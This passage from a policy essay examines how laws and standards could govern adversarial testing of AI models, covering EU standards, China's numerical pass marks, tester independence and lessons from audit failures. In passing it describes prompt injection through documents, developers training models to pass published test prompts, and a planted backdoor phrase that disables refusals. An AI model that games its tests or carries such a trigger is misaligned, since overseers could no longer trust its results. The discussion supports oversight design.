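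The two bodies adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. Once a standard is adopted, the Commission checks it against the law and the original request and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Parliament or a member state can still object afterwards, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

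### What the presumption rewards

The presumption of conformity begins only when the standard is cited in the Official Journal of the EU. After that, if an authority doubts that a provider following the standard complies with the law, the authority has to show why. This is a large benefit, especially for a small company that can't afford to argue about what "robust" means.

The presumption of conformity also affects how hard a company looks for faults. Suppose a standard told providers of exam-marking software to run 500 attacks of known types. A provider that ran them would get the presumption. A competitor that also spent a month inventing new attacks would get no more legal protection, and might find a fault that delayed its launch. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity may still lead companies to do more than the standard requires, but the presumption gives them no reason to. It gives harness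 makers no reason to do extra tests either, but the prescribed drop test covers most of what can go wrong with a harness, whereas a list of known attacks covers much less of what can go wrong with the software.

Following a standard can also let a company skip third-party assessment, as it can for biometric systems. Some product laws let a manufacturer do this by applying all the relevant standards. Under a rule quoted in the guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. A weak standard can therefore both make the test easier and let the company avoid the notified body that might have noticed the problem.

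### Private standards, public law

Private organisations write harmonised standards and companies may choose not to follow them, but the EU's Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law. In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), an Irish dispute over stone that had swelled beneath a building, the Court held that it could interpret the standard for such stone. It stressed that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring" and check the final drafts before citing them. The Commission has since written guidance for the officials who do this, and now cites standards in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation.

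In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), decided in 2024, two non-profit groups wanted free access to standards the standards bodies sell. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people should be able to read the law. The Commission applies the ruling only to standards it has cited. It maintains that minutes, agendas and drafts are not law, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on such documents.

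The 2024 ruling matters for adversarial testing because publishing a test can make it less useful. A published drop test does little harm, since a manufacturer that prepares for it ends up with a harness that survives the drop. But if a standard contained the attack prompts, developers could train their models to refuse those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. A standard that everyone may read can safely describe how to test and what to report, but the prompts need to be kept elsewhere.

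### Who writes the standards, and what they decide

The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which argues that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission replies that turning law into specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It also cites a 2025 questionnaire in which more than half of JTC 21's experts came from civil society groups, public authorities or academia, or were independent.

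The questionnaire doesn't settle the matter. The Commission has no official statistics on whom the experts represent, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each one. An "independent" consultant may work for technology companies, so the complainants want consultants to name their clients. A headcount also doesn't show who has time to write the text. EU grants help a little. They average €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for the European trade unions, but that money covers standards work in every field.

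Some evidence goes against the simplest version of the complaint. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association, leads the working group responsible for the risk and quality management standards. But on 3 December, in its *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), it joined two other business groups in calling for stronger representation of small firms.

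The companies that know most about attacking frontier models are often the ones whose models would face adversarial testing. Excluding them from the committee that writes the standard would produce a worse standard, but a law can require the committee to publish its minutes and its members' employers and clients, so that outsiders can see who argued for a weaker test.

Critics also object that standards committees settle questions of values as if they were engineering questions. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards remain technical tools and do not regulate workers' rights. The Commission points to its own review, the public enquiry, and the power of Parliament and the member states to object. In its checklist, it also tells reviewers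 that a standard should avoid interpreting the law.

That last rule is hard to follow when the law is vague. A harness should clearly stop a worker from hitting the ground, but it is less clear whether a chatbot fails if it tells a drug user which combinations are most dangerous. That information might save a life or encourage drug use, and knowing how to attack a language model doesn't help anyone choose between those concerns. If the legislature doesn't decide which outcomes count as failures, the committee or the developer will have to. The EU's safeguards apply only after someone has written the text, so it is safer to name the harms in the law and let the committee work out how to look for them.

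### What the AI Act standards cover

By July 2026 JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. Those in preparation included standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, bias and data quality. The committee finalised the risk management draft in December 2025, and it then went to the Commission before its public enquiry, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, the trade union confederation.

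CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286, the standard that now gives a presumption of conformity, as a framework for governance, life cycle control and documentation. The standard is useful for running a company well, but it doesn't involve testing AI systems, so it can't show whether the company's product resists attack.

The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was open for comment from May to July (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). It has a clause on adversarial testing that covers choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and setting assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Its clauses on red-team testing and acceptance criteria together take up less than a page, so there can't be much room for detailed pass marks.

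The draft covers attempts by outsiders to alter how a system behaves, including by hiding instructions in a document that a chatbot reads or sending it crafted instructions directly. It also leaves providers considerable freedom, because where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", they may use alternative measures if they justify them in their technical documentation. This is sensible while methods are immature, but the provider makes the first judgement about what is attainable.

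The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* concerns only high-risk systems, so none of the requested standards covers Article 55. The duty in that article therefore still depends on the Act's broad wording and the Code of Practice.

The Commission's checklist may make a good red-teaming standard harder to write. Under the checklist, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should apply to the product rather than to a company's competence or resources. Automated tests fit these criteria well. But the value of an adversarial test depends heavily on the testers' skill and the time they have, and a minimum for either is a requirement about competence or resources. The Commission did cite EN 18286, which covers how a company is run, so it evidently allows such requirements where the Act requires them. Drafters elsewhere could avoid doubt about what a standard may require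 by putting the testers' qualifications and minimum effort in the law.

### Late standards and the Commission's remedy

JTC 21's delays led the EU to amend the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to late standards and late national arrangements. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendment took effect, less than a week before the first of those duties would have begun.

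Smith's *What happened* attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and legal requirements with no counterpart in existing international work. All of these would affect a red-teaming standard too. A legislature that makes a duty depend on a standard that hasn't been written yet gives the committee, and any company on it that prefers delay, some control over when the duty begins.

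The Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation in October 2026. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to any of it. The Commission estimates that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). Requests for standards would have clearer deadlines, other standards organisations could help with urgent or specialised work, and companies could use interim documents to support conformity while a full standard was being developed. The proposal would also write free access to the standards into law. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, and notes that the current system has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies.

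Four years would be an improvement for lifts or building materials, but it is still far too long for attacks on AI. A committee that had started work when ChatGPT launched, at the end of November 2022, would be publishing its standard about now. For AI, the interim documents may be the more useful part of the proposal.

The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may use common specifications, which are technical rules it adopts itself when standards are missing or inadequate. They carry a similar legal benefit, and the Commission can adopt them without waiting for a committee to agree. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write them for the AI Act, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The National Board of Trade Sweden's *Common Specifications* warns that extending them to more laws before the wider reform could cause fragmentation and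 uncertainty, and that the copyright position is unresolved. Those are good reasons to keep common specifications as a fallback, but the law should set a date for using them. It could require the authority to issue its own specification if no adequate standard exists six months before the duty starts.

### China's numerical test

China has taken nearly the opposite approach. Its standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, specifies quantities. The figures below come from TC260-003, the 2024 technical document that preceded it, so anyone borrowing them should check them against the 2025 text. GB/T means a recommended national standard, so China also kept the numbers out of the law itself. Separate regulations impose the duty to undergo a security assessment.

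| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | To pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General questions covering 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Suppose a company tests a chatbot using question banks and samples of the minimum size. The chatbot gives acceptable answers to 930 of the 1,000 general questions (93%). It refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%) and 9 of the 300 it should answer (3%). With these results, it passes.

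A chatbot that refused everything would do perfectly on one of the last two tests and fail the other, so a company can't pass by making its product useless. The fixed minimums also prevent a company from running a token test of only twenty questions.

A bigger weakness of the general test is that a chatbot could answer every question about one risk, such as discrimination, badly and still pass. If the 1,000 questions are spread evenly over the 31 risks, each risk gets about 32, and all 32 could be among the chatbot's 70 bad answers. A minimum score for each risk would fix this, and for the most serious risks a single confirmed failure might be enough to require a repair.

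Random sampling can also mislead if the company controls the draw. Suppose another chatbot would give unacceptable answers to 11% of the whole bank of 2,000 questions. It ought to fail, but it would pass about 9% of the time on a random draw of 1,000. If the company could make ten fresh draws and report only the best, the chatbot would have about a 60% chance of passing at least once. Someone else should make the draw, or the company should have to report every attempt.

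The test in the 2024 document is in effect a benchmark with a pass mark. The provider compiles the question banks and may carry out the assessment itself, so it could train the chatbot on the very questions it will face, or add a filter for their most common words. This would prepare the chatbot for single, direct questions on known subjects, but might do nothing to prepare it for a request that someone builds up over a long conversation, or an instruction hidden in a document.

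### Whether the science is too young to standardise

The best objection to writing a standard now is that it might give legal protection to tests that are already out of date, since, as Kuch and Kirmes point out, AI testing lacks an agreed measure of robustness. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how far the field has to go. It breaks the Act's duties for high-risk systems down into checks that an assessor could carry out. For red-teaming, the assessor checks whether the provider does adversarial testing to uncover vulnerabilities, but there is no minimum effort or pass level, so the assessor could answer yes after a very poor test.

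The problem extends beyond the EU. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. They recommend that countries coordinate evaluations so that the evidence can be compared and reviewed. It is hard to see how countries could do this without some common rules.

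The objection is convincing against universal pass marks and fixed lists of attacks, but much weaker against rules for how testers record their work. Even without a theory of robustness, a standard could already require testers to state what access they had, how long they worked and how many times they tried each attack. It could also require them to keep every successful prompt and rerun it a set number of times after the developer has fixed the problem.

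The legal benefit of following a standard should match what the standard can establish. Following a standard on records, for example, should create a presumption only that the records are adequate. In the EU's system, the citation of a standard normally stands until the Commission replaces or withdraws it, so an outdated test goes on protecting companies. A law could limit this by making the presumption lapse after, say, 18 months unless the authority renews it.

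## Choosing who tests and who pays them

A law that requires adversarial testing has to settle who chooses the tester and who pays them. There are four basic arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Product example | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The maker tests itself | Maker | Maker | Module A | Article 55 of the AI Act |
| The maker hires a tester | Maker | Maker | Notified bodies | FRONTIER Act, White House Accord |
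| A third party assigns the tester | Regulator or another outsider | Ideally a common fund | A pollution experiment in Gujarat, India | Experts whom the Commission may appoint under the AI Act |
| A public body tests | The law | Taxpayers, or makers through fees | Type-approval of cars, in part | NSA testing under S.5061 |

A developer's own testers know the model best and can start before it is finished, but they answer to managers who want to launch it. An outside firm doesn't report to those managers, but it wants them to hire it again. If a regulator assigns the tester, the developer can't switch to a more lenient one. In theory, a public body has no clients to keep, but it may have too few skilled staff or depend on fees from the companies it tests.

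### When the client can go elsewhere

Suppose three firms each offer to attack a developer's new model for €300,000. Last year, one of them found a serious fault that delayed a launch by two months, which cost the developer far more than the fee. The developer has a reason to pick one of the other two. The firms can see what kind of tester gets repeat business, so they have a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe or asks for a favourable report.

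Competition normally improves a service because the buyer suffers when the service is bad. With a safety test, the buyer benefits from a pass, while other people bear much of the harm if the pass was wrong.

Notified bodies work under this pressure. A manufacturer can take its product to any notified body in the EU whose designation covers that kind of product. The EU's model clauses for product laws prevent the most obvious abuses. A manufacturer seeking a type examination must apply to only one notified body and declare in writing that it has done so. A notified body may not tie the pay of its top managers and assessors to the number of assessments they do or to the results. But it can still lose a customer by being strict. The maker of the PIP breast implants chose and paid the notified body that certified it, although that doesn't prove that the fee caused the failure.

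Car makers choose the country in which they seek type-approval, and they choose a technical service from those that the country's authority has designated. The authority is a public body, but both it and the technical service earn fees from the work. Because every member state must accept the others' approvals, an authority known for strictness may lose income to a more lenient one.

Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, mostly dealt with this by adding oversight. The European Commission can now test vehicles itself, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. It also assesses the national approval authorities, which previously had little outside supervision. Those authorities must test a minimum number of vehicles already on the market. The Commission's 2016 proposal would also have routed manufacturers' fees for technical services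 through national authorities, but the final regulation left that out. Car makers still choose where to apply and pay the technical services directly, so they still have a reason to seek a lenient approval, although the reform makes one riskier for everyone involved.

### Inspection stations in New York and Chile

The best evidence on how competition affects testers comes from outside the EU. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million car emissions tests at 11,423 licensed private stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price, but they could attract drivers by passing their cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year. Most stations also sold repairs and servicing, which were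 worth far more than the test.

Each additional station within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised the chance that a car would pass by 0.07 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so among 100,000 cars, one more nearby rival would mean about 70 fewer failures out of roughly 7,000. The result held when the researchers accounted for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood.

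The study was observational, so stations in crowded areas may differ from others in ways the data don't show. Competition is still the more likely explanation. Some stations test only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a city government or a university, so they have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when there were more stations nearby. New stations, which had not yet built up a clientele, reacted to competition more than established ones.

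New York's inspectors had fairly little room for judgement, because they read the result from the car's onboard computer. The state also audited stations nearly 7,000 times in 2010, and revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Someone attacking an AI model has far more discretion. They can stop searching a week early or avoid an awkward line of attack, and nobody reading the report would notice. I therefore expect the problem to be worse in adversarial testing, although no study has measured it there.

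Chile's vehicle inspections support the same conclusion. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found that misreporting began as soon as inspection stations had to compete. Giving each local market to a single operator lowered approval rates and substantially reduced emissions, without making the service worse. Firms could still compete for the contract to run a market, but drivers could no longer look for a more lenient station.

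### The experiment in Gujarat

A regulator can also keep many testers but change how they are assigned work and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly audit by a firm that they chose and paid. The rules included respectable safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common kind in the study.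 Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought so little of the reports that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. About half, selected at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
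- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new rules, the rate of false reports was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of 80%. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. That is fairly small compared with the usual differences between plants, but the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

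Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. This suggests that certifying reputable firms may not solve the problem, because the same firm can report differently when its incentives change.

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each change contributed, because they introduced random assignment, the central fund and the back-checks together. They added pay for accuracy a year later, but the evidence that it helped further is not experimental. The parts also depend on one another. Even with a generous fee, auditors could take side payments if no one checked their work. Back-checks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. The Gujarat results therefore would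 not support a law that adopted only the cheapest part.

The Gujarat experiment and the New York study were both done outside the EU, and a European notified body with a long history and an accreditation to lose may behave better than a small audit firm in Surat. I would not expect the 80% figure to hold in Munich or San Francisco, but the same incentive exists there because it depends only on who can replace the tester.

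Truthful reports also reduced pollution because Gujarat's regulator imposed harsh penalties, including cutting off electricity, when it had evidence that plants were far over the limit. Many AI proposals lack this kind of enforcement. Where a developer may legally ignore a bad report, as under S.5061, a more honest tester will change less.

### How the FRONTIER Act compares

The FRONTIER Act's bans on results-based fees and on financial ties between auditor and developer would prevent some of what went wrong in Gujarat. But the developer would still hire the auditor each year, so an auditor who wrote a harsh report could lose the next contract without anyone breaking the rules.

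The rules are stricter for the licensed verifiers that the very largest developers would have to hire. To get a licence, a verifier would have to report its sources of funding and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Commerce Department would write detailed conflict-of-interest rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law. It could also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which is the closest thing in the bill to a back-check. But the bill does not require a different verifier to do the repeat assessment, and it sets no minimum rate for repeats, whereas auditors in Gujarat knew that one reading in five would be checked.

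The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms would take work in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But the protection removes a common reason for professionals to be careful, the fear of being sued, so the bill relies more on the threat of losing the licence. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk, unless the verifier had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. This is a good rule because it gives verifiers a reason to report problems in writing.

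The bill's drafters seem to have expected trouble with independence. The bill would require Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, to report every year on how independent the verifiers are and what threatens that independence. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), an article in the accounting press, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

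### Borrowing the Gujarat design for AI

A law could go further and copy the experiment. Developers would pay a levy into a fund, perhaps in proportion to their spending on AI. The regulator would keep a list of qualified testers, pick one at random for each model and pay a fee that covers a thorough search.

The small number of AI developers and qualified testers makes this harder. The Gujarat plants numbered in the hundreds, and forty-two audit firms worked at them in 2009. Only six companies signed the White House Accord, and few organisations can competently test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. A tester assigned to a developer this year will probably deal with it again, perhaps as a consultant or an employee. Random assignment would still stop the developer from dismissing a strict tester, but the law would also have to limit other business between them.

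Chile's solution may suit such a small market. The regulator could hold a competition and give the winner a fixed-term contract to test every frontier model for a particular risk. That organisation would have no reason to please any single developer. But anything it failed to think of would go untested in every model, so I would want a second team to examine at least some of them.

Back-checks also need adapting for AI. If an auditor in Gujarat reported clean water and a college found dirty water ten days later, the auditor had probably cut corners. If a second team breaks an AI model that the first team could not, the first team may have been lazy or just unlucky. The regulator would need to compare results over many models to tell which, and that is difficult because there are not many models.

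Alternatively, a regulator could have a developer prepare a copy of its model with a hidden fault, such as a phrase that switches off its refusals, and include that copy among those it sends out for testing. Testers who regularly missed such faults would lose work. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, so the method measures effort and skill only roughly, but it gives the regulator a known right answer to check testers against, which adversarial testing otherwise lacks.

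### Proposals for independent AI auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest set of proposals. It notes that outside assessors now get access to confidential information mostly through one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published.

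They propose three safeguards. Auditors and developers would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from choosing an auditor because it accepts a narrower scope or more lenient contract. People moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait out a cooling-off period, so that an auditor could not write a favorable report and then immediately join the company.

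These rules would help, but Gujarat's old system had certification and compulsory rotation, and more than a quarter of its audits were still false. Brundage and colleagues seem aware of this problem, since they also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want the number of audit providers to grow quickly. If New York is any guide, this could make things worse as long as developers choose their own auditors, so it would be safer to change the payment rules first. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a larger market.

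Factors other than money can also compromise an auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades independence from 0 to 3 on three separate scales. Its audit protocol covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with limited supervision, both as auditors and as the subject of audits.

One scale rates auditors from 0 to 3 by who controls them. Self-review scores 0, a second team in the same reporting line scores 1, and a separate organisation paid by the audited company scores 2. An auditor scores 3 only if someone other than the company appoints and pays it and it has an enforceable right of access. On this scale, the FRONTIER Act's auditors would score 2 and the NSA under S.5061 would probably score 3.

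Testers can also be more or less independent in the technology they use. They increasingly use one AI model to attack or grade another, and two models from the same family may miss the same faults. Suppose a developer's testing misses 20% of faults and an outside auditor's also misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 12%, and if they are perfectly correlated it is 20%, so the auditor adds nothing. Hiring more auditors of the same kind doesn't solve this. The number of independent opinions that *n* such auditors provide is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that number above two.

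The last scale rates evidence by who could have altered it. An AI agent's own account of what it did scores 0, logs the company controls score 1, records that would reveal later tampering score 2, and records the company could not have fabricated score 3.

An audit's overall grade is its lowest score, so an audit gets a 1 if the government appoints and pays the auditor but the auditor relies entirely on logs that the developer could edit. That seems right as a warning, but the lowest score leaves out too much information to be a legal threshold, because an audit scoring 3, 3 and 0 would rank no higher than pure self-review. A law should require the report to give all three scores, as the protocol does.

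Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They used a model with assumed inputs, including how often an internal team reports what it finds, so the figure illustrates how the weaknesses combine and is not a measured detection rate.

### Who picks the Accord's auditors

The White House Accord lets the companies choose their auditors. It names none, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted the day after the signing. The companies are due to hire auditors by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The companies also "aim" to have independent board committees meet by 31 January to review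 compliance.

Professional auditors are among the critics. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then reports favourably on them. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), also by an auditor, adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

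Both have a commercial interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and rules about qualifications could bring established audit firms more work and keep out newcomers, some of which may be small research groups that are better at breaking models than any accountancy firm. Still, the complaint about undercutting fits what happened in Gujarat, where the going price of an audit fell below the cost of doing one. A drafter could accept the auditors' case for disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules but be more sceptical about any credential that only existing audit firms hold. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each lack some of the necessary expertise.

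Desai proposes minimum qualifications for auditors, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of audit quality. These measures would make a poor audit easier to recognise, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor.

### Whether outsiders can test well enough

Developers can reply that an independent tester is little use if it is incompetent. The developer's staff built the model, know how it was trained and can try thousands of attacks on unfinished versions. An outsider with three weeks and restricted access may find only what the developer already knows. The European Commission accepts a version of this argument for innovative products, so product law sometimes allows accredited in-house bodies.

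Qualified people are in short supply. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, says that Illinois's AI safety law requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. Brundage and colleagues, who strongly favour outside audits, concede that the top two of their four levels of assurance are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

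Access is easier to secure than skill because a law can require it. Skill takes longer to build, but the FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for the whole. Cooling-off periods need care because many of the best testers will have recently worked for a developer. Barring them from testing their former employer's models for a year or two would address the most serious conflict of interest while still letting them test other developers' models.

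The developers' argument is a good reason to make them test their own models, but not to let them be the only testers. A developer could test its model first and hand over its records, including the attacks that failed. A tester assigned by the regulator could then rerun a sample of the reported results, which takes much less skill than discovering them, and spend the remaining time on attacks the developer had not tried.

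## Licensing and supervising the testers

No matter who chooses and pays a tester, someone has to decide which organisations are fit to test and check that they do the work properly. In the EU, national authorities designate these organisations, called notified bodies, and supervise them. The EU rewrote its designation and supervision rules for medical devices after a French company sold breast implants with an unapproved filling for more than seven years under a valid certificate.

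### The PIP breast implants

Jean-Claude Mas founded Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) in France in 1991. Its silicone implants went on sale in April 2001. PIP told its notified body, TÜV Rheinland in Cologne, that it filled them with a medical gel from the American supplier NuSil. From October 2002, it filled many of them with a cheap gel it made from industrial silicone.

TÜV Rheinland's task was to assess PIP's quality system, in a procedure much like module H1 of the EU's general template. It approved the system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, PIP also had to submit the implant's design for examination. It did so on 25 February 2004, and TÜV Rheinland issued the certificate 19 days later. The law did not require TÜV Rheinland to test the implants, and the company stresses in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that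 it "never tested the implants manufactured by PIP".

The auditors made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced every one, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). Before each visit, PIP switched production back to the approved gel and hid all signs of the unapproved one, according to Germany's Bundesgerichtshof (2020). PIP's staff also deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from the company's database.

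But they didn't falsify the records for the approved gel, which showed that purchases fell sharply from 2002 and that PIP bought none in 2004. That year it made about 20,000 silicone implants, as many as in the previous three years together. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, accepted that this was an obvious anomaly. An auditor could have noticed it without opening an implant, and could have confirmed it by asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

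The French health agency, now called ANSM, did no better for years. It inspected PIP in June 2001, found many discrepancies, accepted the company's answers and did not inspect it again until 2010. According to ANSM's *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2020), the agency relied between inspections on TÜV Rheinland's checks and on incident reports. Health professionals sent it 8 reports about PIP implants in 2007 and 34 in 2008, 21 of them about ruptures. One surgeon wrote repeatedly and got no reply. The agency did not analyse the 2008 reports until mid-2009, when it had the sales figures to compare them with. After a tip-off, it summoned the company, found some of its answers inconsistent and sent inspectors in March 2010. They discovered the fraud, and the agency suspended the implants on 29 March.

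The agency and the notified body, TÜV Rheinland, each lacked information that the other had. TÜV Rheinland did not send the agency its annual reports, and its lawyers later argued that the rules did not entitle it to the agency's incident reports. If either had seen both sets of reports, it would have had much better reason to be suspicious.

About 30,000 women in France had PIP implants, and more than 18,000 of them had them removed, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. Estimates of the worldwide total range from 300,000 women to more than 400,000. The higher figure, which covers 68 countries, comes from FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). Laboratory tests showed that the gel was an irritant, but French cancer experts found no evidence that it raised the risk of cancer. Mas received a four-year prison sentence for fraud.

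ANSM and the French courts disagreed about whether a surprise visit would have exposed PIP. ANSM saw no obvious reason to think so, given how elaborate the fraud was. The courts concluded that it would have, because the criminal investigation showed that employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. The courts' view is more convincing because they had evidence about PIP's daily routine, whereas the agency was explaining why its own inspectors had stayed away for almost nine years.

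### An application for a hip that didn't exist

PIP deceived its notified body, so the case doesn't show what a notified body would do with an honest description of a dangerous product. In 2012 the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tried to find out. They invented an all-metal hip replacement, the Changi TMH, based on a device that its maker had recalled worldwide for safety reasons. Undercover reporters presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). The EU had 78 notified bodies for medical devices at the time.

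The reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a meeting in a Seoul office block where they discussed a licence to sell the hip to European patients. According to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic provisionally approved the hip, and a representative of one body said they were on the side of the manufacturer and not the patients.

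No notified body certified the hip. A spokesman for SGS, one of the firms involved, said the company would have caught the problem in its technical review and denied the hip a CE mark, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. Hungary's authorities investigated the bodies in their country and found that none had issued a certificate, signed a contract or even made an offer. The test is therefore better evidence of how these firms talked to potential customers than of how their engineers work. Such evidence is still useful to a supervisor, because a tester that promises leniency in a sales meeting puts pressure on its technical staff. An authority that licenses AI testers could send them sham clients too, at little cost.

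### Stricter rules for notified bodies

In September 2013 the European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 920/2013, which changed how countries designate notified bodies. Previously, each country vetted its own bodies, although their certificates were valid throughout the EU. The regulation introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other EU countries visit the applicant together with the national authority. A country that wants to attract certification business can therefore no longer approve its own firms without other countries seeing their work.

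The second measure was a recommendation on how notified bodies should audit manufacturers. It called for unannounced audits at least once every three years, and more often for high-risk devices, in which auditors would check a recently made device against the approved design. The 1993 directive had allowed surprise visits, but twenty years later the European Commission observed that there was still no "established practice" for them. Notified bodies had evidently been reluctant to impose them on their clients.

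The Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) has required such checks since May 2021. Its rules closely match the failures at PIP, and most have an equivalent in AI.
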